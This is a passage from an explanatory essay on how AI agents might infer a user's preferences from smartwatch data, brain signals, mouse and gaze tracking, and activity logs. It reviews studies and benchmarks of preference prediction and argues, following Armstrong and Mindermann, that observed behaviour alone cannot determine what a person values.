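*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) tested how well watch data match what people report about themselves. For three months, 781 students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 and answered short questions on their phones four times a day. The study is part of a larger programme that aims to give early warning of depression. Participants in such studies find the questions burdensome, and many researchers hope that wearables can replace some of them.

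The watch's sleep readings agreed fairly well with the students' own reports. The association was weaker for tiredness, and for most students the two measures of stress did not overlap. Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* states that people rarely reported feeling stressed when their watches indicated stress. In Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren't That Good at Measuring Stress*, Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, calls the correlation "basically zero". The watch gave the opposite result in a quarter of cases, according to Leiden University's summary of press coverage.

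The finding applies to "most individuals", so some people's scores may still follow their feelings. Dana could be one of them, but to find out, her agent would have to ask her several times how she felt and compare her answers with the scores.

The result for sleep makes sense, because sleep is a bodily state that clearly affects movement and heart rate. Sleep data may also be the watch's most useful contribution to the takeaway question. If Dana orders far more often after short nights, the agent has some reason to suspect exhaustion and to treat those orders as weaker evidence of what she likes. It should be more careful with a direct estimate of how tired she feels, since the study found a weaker match there.

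### What the stress score does measure

In TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert*, a reviewer disputes that the result counts against the watches and calls the critical headlines "pretty much baseless". The reviewer argues that Garmin's score describes physiological stress, which can rise with exercise or excitement as well as worry, and that the watch was not designed to record mood.

This is a reasonable defence of Garmin, and the researchers themselves suggest that the watch and the questions may measure different things. But if the score doesn't measure felt stress, an agent shouldn't conclude from a "high stress" reading that its user is having a bad time.

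A newer watch than the Vivosmart 4, which went on sale in 2018, may well detect heartbeats more accurately. However, the5krunner attributes the errors in heart rate variability to the type of sensor, not its age, and excitement and fear would be hard to tell apart even with a perfect heart monitor.

The evidence that the score tracks arousal is better. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, studied the same model in a laboratory. Sixty people rested and did mentally stressful tasks while also wearing a chest strap that recorded the heart's electrical activity. The Garmin score differed significantly between rest and stress, and it correlated with heart rate and RMSSD. But it helped only marginally to predict how stressed people said they felt, and plain heart rate predicted this better.

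Bodily signals should also be easier to interpret in a laboratory than in daily life. Stressful laboratory tasks are unpleasant for most people, so high arousal and low valence tend to occur together, and a measure of one can stand in for the other. In an ordinary week, arousal may be high both before a stressful deadline and during an enjoyable choir practice, so it is a less reliable guide to valence.

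### Wanting and liking

Even if the watch could measure pleasure, the agent would still need to know how pleasure relates to wanting, and the brain can produce one without the other. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Wanting depends heavily on the brain chemical dopamine, while liking depends on it much less.

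Some of the evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. They stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. Yet they still licked their lips, much as other rats do, when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat more without making them show more signs of enjoying the food. Berridge and Robinson used this distinction between wanting and enjoying to explain addiction, in which a person can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

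Dana's takeaways could be a mild everyday version of this. At ten at night she may feel a strong urge to open the app and then hardly enjoy the meal. Her bank record would show every order, but not her disappointment.

The reverse could happen with choir. At six on a Thursday she may want to go home, but by eight she may be delighted that she didn't. If an agent offered to cancel at six, she might say yes, even though at nine she would say she never wants to miss it. Her heart might beat faster both when she looks forward to something and when she enjoys it, so the agent would also have to know what was happening when the watch took the reading.

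Wanting in this technical sense also differs from a reflective preference. Dana can feel a pull towards takeaway, enjoy it when it comes and still decide on reflection that she would rather cook. Even a sensor that measured both wanting and liking perfectly would not show the agent how she weighs them against everything else she cares about.

### Brain signals as a reward

An agent can also use brain activity as feedback. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices a mistake, EEG can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. The person doesn't have to press a button or even decide to give feedback.

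*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used these responses to help software learn three simple grid games. Five people watched a program make a move every 1.5 seconds while EEG recorded their reactions. A decoder trained on one game could recognise errors in another, and the feedback made learning 2.25 times faster. Because the decoder made mistakes, the team treated the responses as coming from a person who usually, but not always, favours the better move, which is essentially Boltzmann rationality.

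In a later study, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. For each movement, the decoder estimated the probability p of an error response, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p in addition to rewards for the task itself. Late in training, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for an arm given a detailed hand-made reward and 0 per cent for one rewarded only for finishing and penalised for collisions.

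That is a large gain over the simplest reward, but the researchers replayed EEG from an earlier experiment in which 12 people had watched a different robot, so none of the signals were responses to this arm. The experiment shows that a noisy error signal can help train a robot, but not that the robot learned what any of those 12 people would have preferred it to do.

The effect also depends on how much weight the signal gets. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the formula

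total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

With α at 0.3, a movement that the decoder thinks 90 per cent likely to look wrong loses 0.12. The team tried five weights on another simulated arm:

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no brain signal) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

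Results varied widely, so small differences in the table mean little. At the heaviest weight, though, the arm had the fewest collisions and also the least success, and Kim and colleagues think it had become too cautious. For the earlier pick-and-place task, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) reported the best results with the heaviest of three weights, 0.7. The reward formulas differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a good weight for one task need not suit another. The researchers could find a good weight because they knew which movements completed the task, whereas Dana's agent has no such independent score for her evening.

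### What the decoder learns to predict

A decoder learns from labelled examples, so who supplied the labels matters. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people watching or controlling a robot and two video games. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood flow in the front of the brain through a headband. They then trained models to estimate from the recordings how well the player or robot was doing. The models reached an average F1 score of 0.67 when classifying performance into two levels and 0.46 for three.

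Models trained on other people transferred poorly to a new person. Adding a small sample of that person's own data raised average scores by 17 per cent for two levels and 41 per cent for three. This suggests an agent would need a baseline for each user before it could make much use of a signal like this.

A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot. Adding the signal to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to adjust the robot's estimates of the future reward from each action helped much more. Adding noise to the decoder's output reduced the gains, so the signal accounted for some of the improvement.

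But the labels came from comparing each action with what near-optimal software would have done. The decoder therefore learned to predict whether the robot was doing well, which Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge may not match what the person thought. The two are probably close when a robot is placing a cube on a table, but software can't determine which fare is best for Dana's train journey without already knowing her preferences.

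*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used people's own judgements to label their brain recordings. Ten participants each looked at 130 AI-generated images and rated them satisfactory or not, while a 64-electrode cap recorded their brain activity. The best model predicted the ratings with 81 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had excluded images that a participant rated differently the second time, which removed many of the cases where people weren't sure what they thought, and an agent would encounter those cases too.

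The team then built a system that tried again whenever the EEG suggested dissatisfaction. With GPT-4o as the image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65 to 92 per cent. But the comparison was with the first image, not with a system that retried without EEG, so some or all of the gain could come from trying again. The signal also showed only whether a person was satisfied, not what they wanted changed. Most users could give the same information with one tap, but the researchers mainly have in mind people who can't easily speak or move, for whom even a yes or no would be valuable.

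Bodily signals are harder to interpret during ordinary conversation. In a pilot study, *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026), two people watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target. From their EEG, decoders could tell the two kinds of jump apart with 67 and 64 per cent accuracy. The researchers then used the same decoders while the participants talked with an AI system that completed sentences with expected or unexpected words. The decoders' output fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to those words.

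Two people are too few to settle much, but Mihić Zidar and colleagues give a plausible reason for the failure. A jump happens at a definite moment and is clearly right or wrong, whereas the meaning of a sentence builds up over time. Listeners also don't necessarily object to a word they didn't expect. Dana would be surprised if her agent found her usual journey at half the price, but she would still want the ticket.

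### Mouse movements and gaze

Software can record eye movements with an ordinary webcam, and mouse movements without any extra equipment. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected both from 59 online workers during 1,336 question-and-answer tasks with language models. About ten times a second, a website recorded the mouse's position and estimated where the worker was looking. In about half the tasks, the worker compared two answers side by side.

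Models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64 per cent with mouse and gaze data. It reached 63 per cent without the gaze data and 61 per cent without the mouse data, so the mouse data helped more.

The 64 per cent is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. A forest that used every measurement reached 61 per cent.

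Mouse data worked well partly because people had to scroll through long answers. They tended to spend more time on answers they liked and to read them to the end. For short answers, which need no scrolling, the model relied more on gaze. Chang and colleagues also used the predictions to train eight language models. Another language model judged the answers on a ten-point scale. The answers improved by 0.35 points using mouse data without gaze, 0.19 using both and 0.12 using only text. Webcam estimates of gaze are noisy, and adding them seems to have made the training worse.

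Time spent reading measures attention, and people attend to things for various reasons. Dana might study a fare for a long time because she likes it or because the refund conditions confuse her. Scrolling and gaze could be more useful for working out which options she was choosing between. When she missed the cheaper ticket further down the page, the agent could have seen from a scroll record that the ticket never appeared on her screen.

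### Learning from the body's response

*Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a design for a wearable system in which a small language model, running on the user's device, can adjust a room's temperature, lighting or sound. Every five minutes, the model receives a summary of heart rate, skin conductance and other measurements, along with the user's schedule and a record of past adjustments. It then decides whether to intervene, wait or do nothing.

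The design accounts for the ambiguity of bodily signals. One of its classifiers distinguishes stress from amusement, and the language model treats the result as evidence to weigh against the context. The model drafts an assessment and checks it before acting.

The system's weak point is that it judges an intervention by the near-term response of the user's body. Its short-term memory holds the last five interventions, each with its context and that response. It builds longer-term patterns from these episodes, and treats a preference as learned only after at least 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity. If it dimmed the lights and Dana's heart rate fell, it could record a success whether or not she liked sitting in the dark. Getting her to leave choir early would probably also count as a success, even if she wanted to stay.

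Arousal also falls on its own. Suppose 60 per cent of Dana's high readings would return to normal within half an hour whatever the agent did. A change in lighting that had no effect would then appear to work about 12 times out of 20. To find out whether the lighting helped, the agent would need to leave it unchanged on some similar occasions and compare the results.

Mun and colleagues tested the design on 1,600 simulated decisions. Two versions chose the right action 78 and 81 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a system with fixed rules. Without its memory, one version chose the right kind of adjustment about 60 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent. So a small model can make good use of a personal history. But the simulator, not a person, determined the right answers, and it did not model users who reject a change because of their mood. The researchers leave it to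 future trials to test whether the results carry over to real users.

### When a bodily signal is evidence about a preference

A personal baseline helps only if it fits the situation. Suppose Dana's stress score is 72 at eight on a Thursday evening. Her evening average is 40 with a standard deviation of 16, so the reading is two standard deviations above normal and looks alarming. But if her average for Thursday evenings, when she has choir, is 70 with a standard deviation of 8, then 72 is ordinary. A score of 95 would be unusual even for a Thursday, and the agent could reasonably conclude that something was different, but not that anything was wrong.

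The agent can use the calendar to choose a baseline and to help rule out explanations such as a run or a late meeting. The calendar doesn't show whether what Dana felt was pleasant or unpleasant. The simplest way to find out is to ask her how choir was, on several Thursdays and preferably after she has had time to get home. If she keeps saying she loved it, the agent learns what a high score means for her at choir, but it shouldn't assume the same score means the same thing in a budget meeting.

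Under those conditions, some bodily signals are useful evidence. Sleep data can help explain a choice, and gaze can help show which options a person noticed. Heart rate and stress scores can identify moments worth asking about. In the laboratory, brain signals can reveal that someone has noticed an error or disliked an image, but this requires equipment that few people would wear at home. The agent cannot read a preference directly from the sensor in any of these cases.

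Self-reports have faults too, since people misremember and answer differently at six o'clock than at nine. Fried recommends combining them with wearable data. But for a question as simple as whether Dana likes choir, her answer is much better evidence than her pulse, and once she has given it, the data from her watch adds little.

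## How accurately do current models infer a user's preferences?

Researchers test how accurately a model infers a person's preferences by having it predict something it hasn't been shown, such as the person's survey answers or their choices the following week. The score means little unless researchers also measure how often the model is right without any information about that person. For example, most people prefer a direct train to one with two changes, so a model can predict that preference without using the person's data.

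### Survey answers and a month of daily logs

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes JARVIS-Bench, a test of 54 language models. Forty-two people, most of them in the United States, used a phone app for 28 to 44 days to log their meals, work, shopping, travel, entertainment and sleep. Each person also answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences. The models then predicted those answers, given increasing amounts of information.

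| What the model could read | Mean of 54 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| First 14 days of the log | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Full log | 47.2% | 55.0% |
| Full log and a persona description | 50.7% | 58.9% |
| All of this and a summary of the person's survey answers | 61.7% | 73.2% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent. Even without user data, the models scored higher because some answers are more common than others. The full log added about 12 points, most of them from the first two weeks, and the persona description added another 3.5.

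GPT-6 Astra did best from the log alone, getting 55.0 per cent of answers right. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got 43.4 per cent right with the same log. The two models scored almost the same without user data, so Astra's lead came from making better use of the log, not from better guesses about what people in general prefer.

The summary behind the 73.2 per cent in the last row was deliberately vague and named no question or option, but it came from the answers that the model had to predict, so the figure does not measure inference from behaviour. Even with this help, the best model got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

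Questions that spanned several areas of life were the hardest. GPT-6 Astra answered 67.1 per cent of them correctly when it had the summary. An agent that understood Dana's meals and her working hours separately might still miss how one affects the other.

### How much the real events contributed

People's own logs had gaps, so the researchers used a language model to add invented events around the real ones. About half of the events in the final logs are invented. The model worked from a profile of each person and the summary of their survey answers, and it wrote events that hinted at particular answers. If Dana had said in the survey that she hates wasting food, for example, the model might have added an evening when she ate leftovers. Another model could then infer her answer from an event that the first model had written to fit it.

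The researchers repeated the test on four models with the synthetic events removed:

| Model | No user data | Real events only | Real and synthetic events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

The real events raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 3.4 points, and the synthetic events raised it by another 11. The smallest model did worse with the real events than with no data.

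Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the synthetic events strengthen a signal that was already there. They point out that removing these events lowers the score by only 3 to 6 points when the model also has the summary of survey answers. But that summary contains much of the same information, so we would expect a small loss even if their conclusion were wrong. The number of events doesn't explain the difference either. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.8 per cent with the first 14 days of the mixed log, which contained no more events than the full set of real ones.

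The scores of 47.2 and 55.0 per cent therefore probably overestimate what models can learn from a month of ordinary self-tracking. The choice of participants may have raised them further, because the researchers dropped 28 of the 70 people they recruited, including eight who did not confirm that the expanded log felt like a plausible period of their own life.

However, GPT-6 Astra was not among the four models in the repeat test, and it may infer more from real events than they did. Dana's agent would also have her messages and bank records, which could reveal things people don't bother to log.

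Some of the shortfall may come from how developers train general-purpose models. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* that this training rewards answers that people find helpful or socially desirable, rather than answers that capture how individuals differ. When such models score people's personalities from text, they tend to inflate desirable traits and make people look more alike. A model with this bias might assume that Dana would rather cook because cooking seems more socially desirable.

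Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments, predicted individual answers and choices with an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent across 29 kinds of data. Leading general models scored 39.3 to 41.8 per cent. Specialised training therefore improved accuracy substantially, but Chiron still got about half of its predictions wrong. Its estimates of people's traits had an average correlation of 0.39 with what they reported about themselves, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between people.

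### When help is wanted and how the user feels

JARVIS-Bench also tested whether models could tell when a person wanted help. Participants had marked such moments in their logs and noted why. The test covered only ten older models, from the GPT-5, Qwen and Gemma families, so the results may understate what current models can do.

The test used 254 events from 15 people, who had wanted help at 111 of them. From written logs, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.705. An agent that offered help every time would have scored

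F1 = 2 × 111 / (254 + 111) ≈ 0.61

Four of the ten models did no better than that. The best model's score fell to 0.451 when the researchers averaged each person's score, because a few people with many events had dominated the pooled result.

Inferring why someone wanted help was harder still, and the models' reasons matched the participants' own at most 39.6 per cent of the time. For example, an agent could correctly guess that Dana would welcome help at ten at night but then order her dinner when she wanted a later start the next morning.

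The results for mood have a similar weakness. The best model correctly classified 69.9 per cent of 123 events as positive, negative or mixed, but always answering "positive" would have scored 63.4 per cent, because 78 of the events were positive. A model might therefore guess that Dana enjoys choir mainly because people enjoyed most of the events in the test. When the models had to pick the particular moods that people had recorded, the best F1 score was 0.411.

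### Choices compared with instructions

When Dana asks her agent for the cheapest fare, it may infer a different preference from her earlier bookings. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) used an experiment with lotteries to compare instructions and choices as evidence of what people prefer.

The analysis covered 267 adults in the United States. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing. They then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

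An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 65 per cent of people's new choices when it had no information about them. Its accuracy rose to 71 per cent when it had read their instructions, and to 74 per cent when it had seen their earlier choices instead.

Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each person's first 13 choices. It values an amount of money x as

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

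where a higher r means that the person is more averse to risk. At r = 0.5, the value is proportional to the square root of the amount. A certain 20 then scores 4.47 and an even chance of 50 scores 3.54, so the person takes the certain 20 even though the gamble pays 25 on average. The model allows for errors in the same way as Boltzmann rationality. It matched 75 per cent of the new choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from the AI agent's 74. For a narrow and well-studied kind of decision, the language model had no advantage over a simple formula.

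With two informative earlier choices, the agent did as well as it did with written instructions. Two easy choices raised its score only to 68 per cent, because almost everyone makes those the same way. Likewise, if Dana picks a journey for 30 over an identical one for 40, her agent learns almost nothing about her. If she picks a slow journey for 30 over a much faster one for 55, it learns something about how much she would pay to save time.

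The participants' instructions did worse mainly because they left out useful information. When Claude wrote instructions based on the same 13 choices, an agent that followed them matched 73 per cent of the new choices, which closed the gap with the choice data. Claude's instructions were over six times as long as the participants' and referred to expected value much more often. So words can convey these preferences, but people found them hard to write down. Instructions written by GPT-5.4, however, did no better than the participants' own.

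The averages hide large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked all participants which agent they would want making choices for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the agent that predicted them better, not significantly more than chance. Dana might therefore be a poor judge of whether her agent should rely on her instructions or her bookings.

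Language models can also rely too heavily on what people say. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 people playing a repeated game against AI agents. In each round, both sides could talk before deciding whether to cooperate. Eight open-weight models predicted the people's decisions about as well from past decisions alone as with the conversations added.

Adding the current round's conversation raised the models' accuracy from 76 to 95 per cent when people kept their word, but lowered it from 65 to 17 per cent when they broke it. When people announced a decision they had not yet made in that game, they followed through 40 per cent of the time, while the models' average predicted probability was 69 per cent.

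Unlike Dana, who has no reason to mislead her own agent, players in this game could gain by misleading their opponent. But Dana may sincerely say on Sunday that she will cook all week and then not do it, and a model that takes such statements at face value would wrongly plan on her cooking every day.

### Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory

*BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the trades of 2,000 accounts on prediction markets, where people bet real money on future events. Without any history, models were right 53 per cent of the time about which side of a bet an account would end up on. GPT-5.4 reached 73 per cent when it had a profile based on the account's earlier behaviour. In predicting whether a single trade would be a purchase or a sale, it was right 75 per cent of the time with the account's recent trades and 69 per cent with a profile.

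The best form of user data therefore depends on what the agent needs to predict. A profile could help it predict what kinds of journeys Dana generally likes, while the last few hours of her calendar might be a better guide to whether she will order takeaway tonight.

Both market tasks had only a few possible answers. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) set a much more open one. They recorded a month of phone use by 20 people and trained a model for each person to predict what they would do next. Another language model scored the similarity between the predicted and actual sequences of actions from 0 to 1. Only 17.1 per cent of predictions scored 0.5 or more, rising to 26 per cent for high-confidence predictions. Because the models had thousands of possible actions to choose from, these results don't show that they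 captured people's preferences less well than the market models captured the traders'.

### What counts as a correct prediction

JARVIS-Bench compares a model's predictions with the user's own answers, and the lottery experiment compares them with the user's later choices. These two standards can give different results. Suppose Dana says in a survey that she prefers home cooking, then orders takeaway on three of the next four work nights. A model that predicts "takeaway" is wrong according to her survey answer but mostly right according to her choices.

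Neither standard distinguishes a preference from a mistake. If Dana misreads the refund terms and buys a ticket she will regret, an agent is marked correct for predicting that purchase and wrong for picking the ticket she would have wanted had she understood the terms.

The lottery experiment included choices that might be mistakes of this kind. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed 30 to an 80 per cent chance of 45. If both chances of winning are divided by four, the options become a 25 per cent chance of 30 and a 20 per cent chance of 45. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, the person should still choose the 30, but many people switch to the 45. This may be an error, or they may have chosen the 30 at first simply because they like certainty.

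Three-quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general type. Each additional inconsistency lowered the prediction score of the agent given written instructions by 4.1 points and that of the agent given past choices by 2.6. The agents' scores did not differ significantly among people who showed none, so the advantage of choices over instructions came largely from people who departed from the standard theory. If those departures are mistakes, some of the advantage comes from reproducing them. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices diverge. How well a model predicts choices does not settle whether choices should be the standard.

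People are also inconsistent from one day to the next, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Suppose Dana chooses between pairs of lotteries and, 90 per cent of the time, picks the one she prefers. Even an agent that knew her preferences perfectly would match only 90 per cent of her choices. If she faced the same pairs twice, she would repeat her first choice 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

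*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses data from 2,058 people who did the same 17 tasks on two occasions, which lets researchers compare a model's accuracy with how well people reproduce their own answers. JARVIS-Bench and the lottery experiment have no such comparison, so it is hard to say how much better a model could do on them.

### Invented users with known preferences

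Researchers can avoid these problems by inventing users and deciding in advance what those users prefer. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) uses ten personas with twelve preferences each, such as driving instead of cycling. An AI agent then acted out each preference on a shopping site, a discussion forum or a map, which produced 120 browsing records.

GPT-5 recovered about 52 per cent of the personas' preferences from these records. It could also read the acting agent's reasoning, which a real user's browsing history would not include. Two people who looked at 60 of the records, with the preferences removed, identified an average of 86 per cent. The comparison is not exact, because they worked from single records while GPT-5 summarised all of a persona's records together, but it suggests that the evidence was usually there and that the model missed much of it.

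The 52 per cent is the share of the personas' preferences that GPT-5 found, whereas the 76 per cent in Shaikh and colleagues' email study is the share of the system's statements that participants judged accurate. An agent could write ten true statements about Dana's spending and still miss that she sings in a choir. Some systems in the email study focused too much on one part of a person's life, such as a hobby or a recent purchase.

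Shin and colleagues also gave agents 480 tasks that they could complete correctly only by using the right preferences. The best results, all from Gemini 3 Pro except the one without user data, were:

| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No user data | 9.2% |
| Past browsing records, searched for each task | 15.6% |
| A reconstructed profile | 17.7% |
| The persona's full, correct profile | 68.3% |
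| Only the preferences needed for the task | 82.9% |

When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the records of a persona whose preferences opposed the user's, its success rate fell from 15.6 to 7.5 per cent, about the same as with no user data. So the right user's records helped, but far less than a correct statement of the preferences.

The agents lost information at several stages. Their search found a relevant record for 72 per cent of tasks, but their actions were consistent with the right preference in only 22 to 30 per cent. Even in those cases, Gemini 3 Pro completed fewer than half the tasks. Agents clicked on the wrong things, repeated the same steps or did not stop when they had finished. Newer models may make fewer such errors.

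Tasks that combined preferences were harder still. GPT-5.4 completed 20 per cent of tasks that depended on one preference and 5 per cent of those that depended on two. Dana's request for a cheap fare on a Thursday depends on at least two, because the agent has to consider both price and choir.

Even agents that were better at inferring preferences would still need to ask users some questions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, distinguishes between details an agent can infer from a user's history and details it can learn only by asking, such as the circumstances of the current occasion. An agent might infer from Dana's past bookings that she nearly always takes the cheapest train, but it would have to ask whether she needs to arrive rested this time.

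## Why can behaviour alone not settle what a person values?

An agent that correctly predicted all of Dana's choices would order her a takeaway on most working nights, because that is what she does. Its accuracy would not show whether she wants the takeaways or keeps making a mistake she would like help to avoid. To find out, the agent would also need to know how she makes her choices.

### Planners and rewards

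Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p represents how they turn wants into actions, including all their biases and lapses. Together these produce a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation:

p(R) = π

An agent can observe actions, but it has to infer both the planner and the reward. Its behavioural model is its guess at the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the agent already knows the whole policy, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. Even then, different pairs of planner and reward fit. Here are three for Dana's takeaways:

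| What Dana wants | How she chooses | What she does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeaway | She picks what is best for her | Orders takeaway | Ordering it for her |
| Anything but takeaway | She picks what is worst for her | Orders takeaway | Stopping the order |
| To cook | She gives too much weight to the present | Orders takeaway | Making it easier to cook |

Every possible reward function fits Dana's behaviour, because we can pair any reward function with a planner that does whatever Dana does, regardless of the reward.

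Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Adding the same constant to every reward changes neither what Dana would do nor how an agent should help her. Some ambiguities disappear if the agent can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. When the person may be irrational, more environments need not help, because some planner will explain whatever the person does in each of them. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either, because whatever the agent does, under some reward function consistent with Dana's behaviour it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

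### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

The theory that Dana always picks what is worst for her sounds absurd. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor, which might seem to rule this one out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

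A program that produces Dana's planner and reward needs only a little extra code to produce her policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer who starts from the policy can also write three useless pairs with very little extra code:

- Dana wants nothing, and her planner simply follows the policy.
- Dana wants only to do whatever she does, and she does it.
- Dana wants to avoid whatever she does, and she always picks the worst option.

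These are therefore among the simplest explanations. An agent that accepted the first would have nothing to aim for, and one that accepted the second would just copy her.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has an opposite that is about as simple. If the agent reverses the sign of every reward and assumes that Dana picks the lowest score instead of the highest, it predicts the same behaviour. The ordinary version might be a few symbols shorter in a particular programming language, but "pick the lowest score" is no more complicated than "pick the highest score".

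Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation of a person's behaviour most people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to include detailed information about biases. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation would have to include how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

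This part of the argument is a conjecture and is weaker than the rest. Human behaviour is complicated too, so a complicated account of wants and biases could still be the shortest way to produce it. Even then, the same account with the signs reversed would be almost as short.

To choose between these explanations, an agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These concern what a person wants, or what counts as choosing well, and nobody can deduce them from observation alone. "Dana chooses badly when she is tired" is one example. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers too, so people who agree about somebody's mistakes must share assumptions that go beyond what they have seen.

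A few assumptions can narrow the possibilities considerably. If the agent assumes that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, it can rule out the idea that Dana always picks the worst option. But simple rules can miss some cases. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, for example, would exclude all three useless pairs and still allow a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

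### How a bias can mislead the agent

Suppose cooking would bring Dana a benefit of 10, but only later, when she sleeps better and has more money left. A takeaway would bring her a benefit of 6 now. In the moment, she halves the value of anything that comes later, so she compares 6 with 5 and orders the takeaway, which leaves her 4 worse off by her own figures.

A learner that assumes she has no bias will infer that she values takeaway more. If her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, and takeaway is worth 1 more to her than cooking in the moment, she orders on 73 per cent of nights. An unbiased person would order just as often if takeaway really were worth 1 more to them. After thousands of nights, the learner would predict how often she orders almost perfectly, but it would also assign a probability close to 1 to the false conclusion that she values takeaway more.

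The evening choices depend on the value of cooking multiplied by the weight that Dana gives to later benefits. If takeaway is worth 6, every row of this table predicts the same behaviour:

| Weight on later benefits | Value of cooking | Better for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 5 | Takeaway, by 1 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | Cooking, by 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | Cooking, by 4 |
| 0.25 | 20 | Cooking, by 14 |

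The agent could learn more by seeing Dana choose at a different time. If she decided at breakfast what to have for dinner, both benefits would lie in the future. She would compare 3 for takeaway with 5 for cooking, and choose cooking about 88 per cent of the time. An unbiased person with fixed values would not do that and still order takeaway on most evenings, so the agent could tell that something had changed during the day.

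Suppose Dana decides at breakfast not to order takeaway, then orders it at ten that night. Her agent can't tell from her behaviour alone which choice was the mistake. She may have given in to an impulse at night, or she may have forgotten at breakfast how tired she would be, in which case takeaway really was better for her by the time she got home.

### Doing better than imitation

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion with what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". In this problem, an agent has unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

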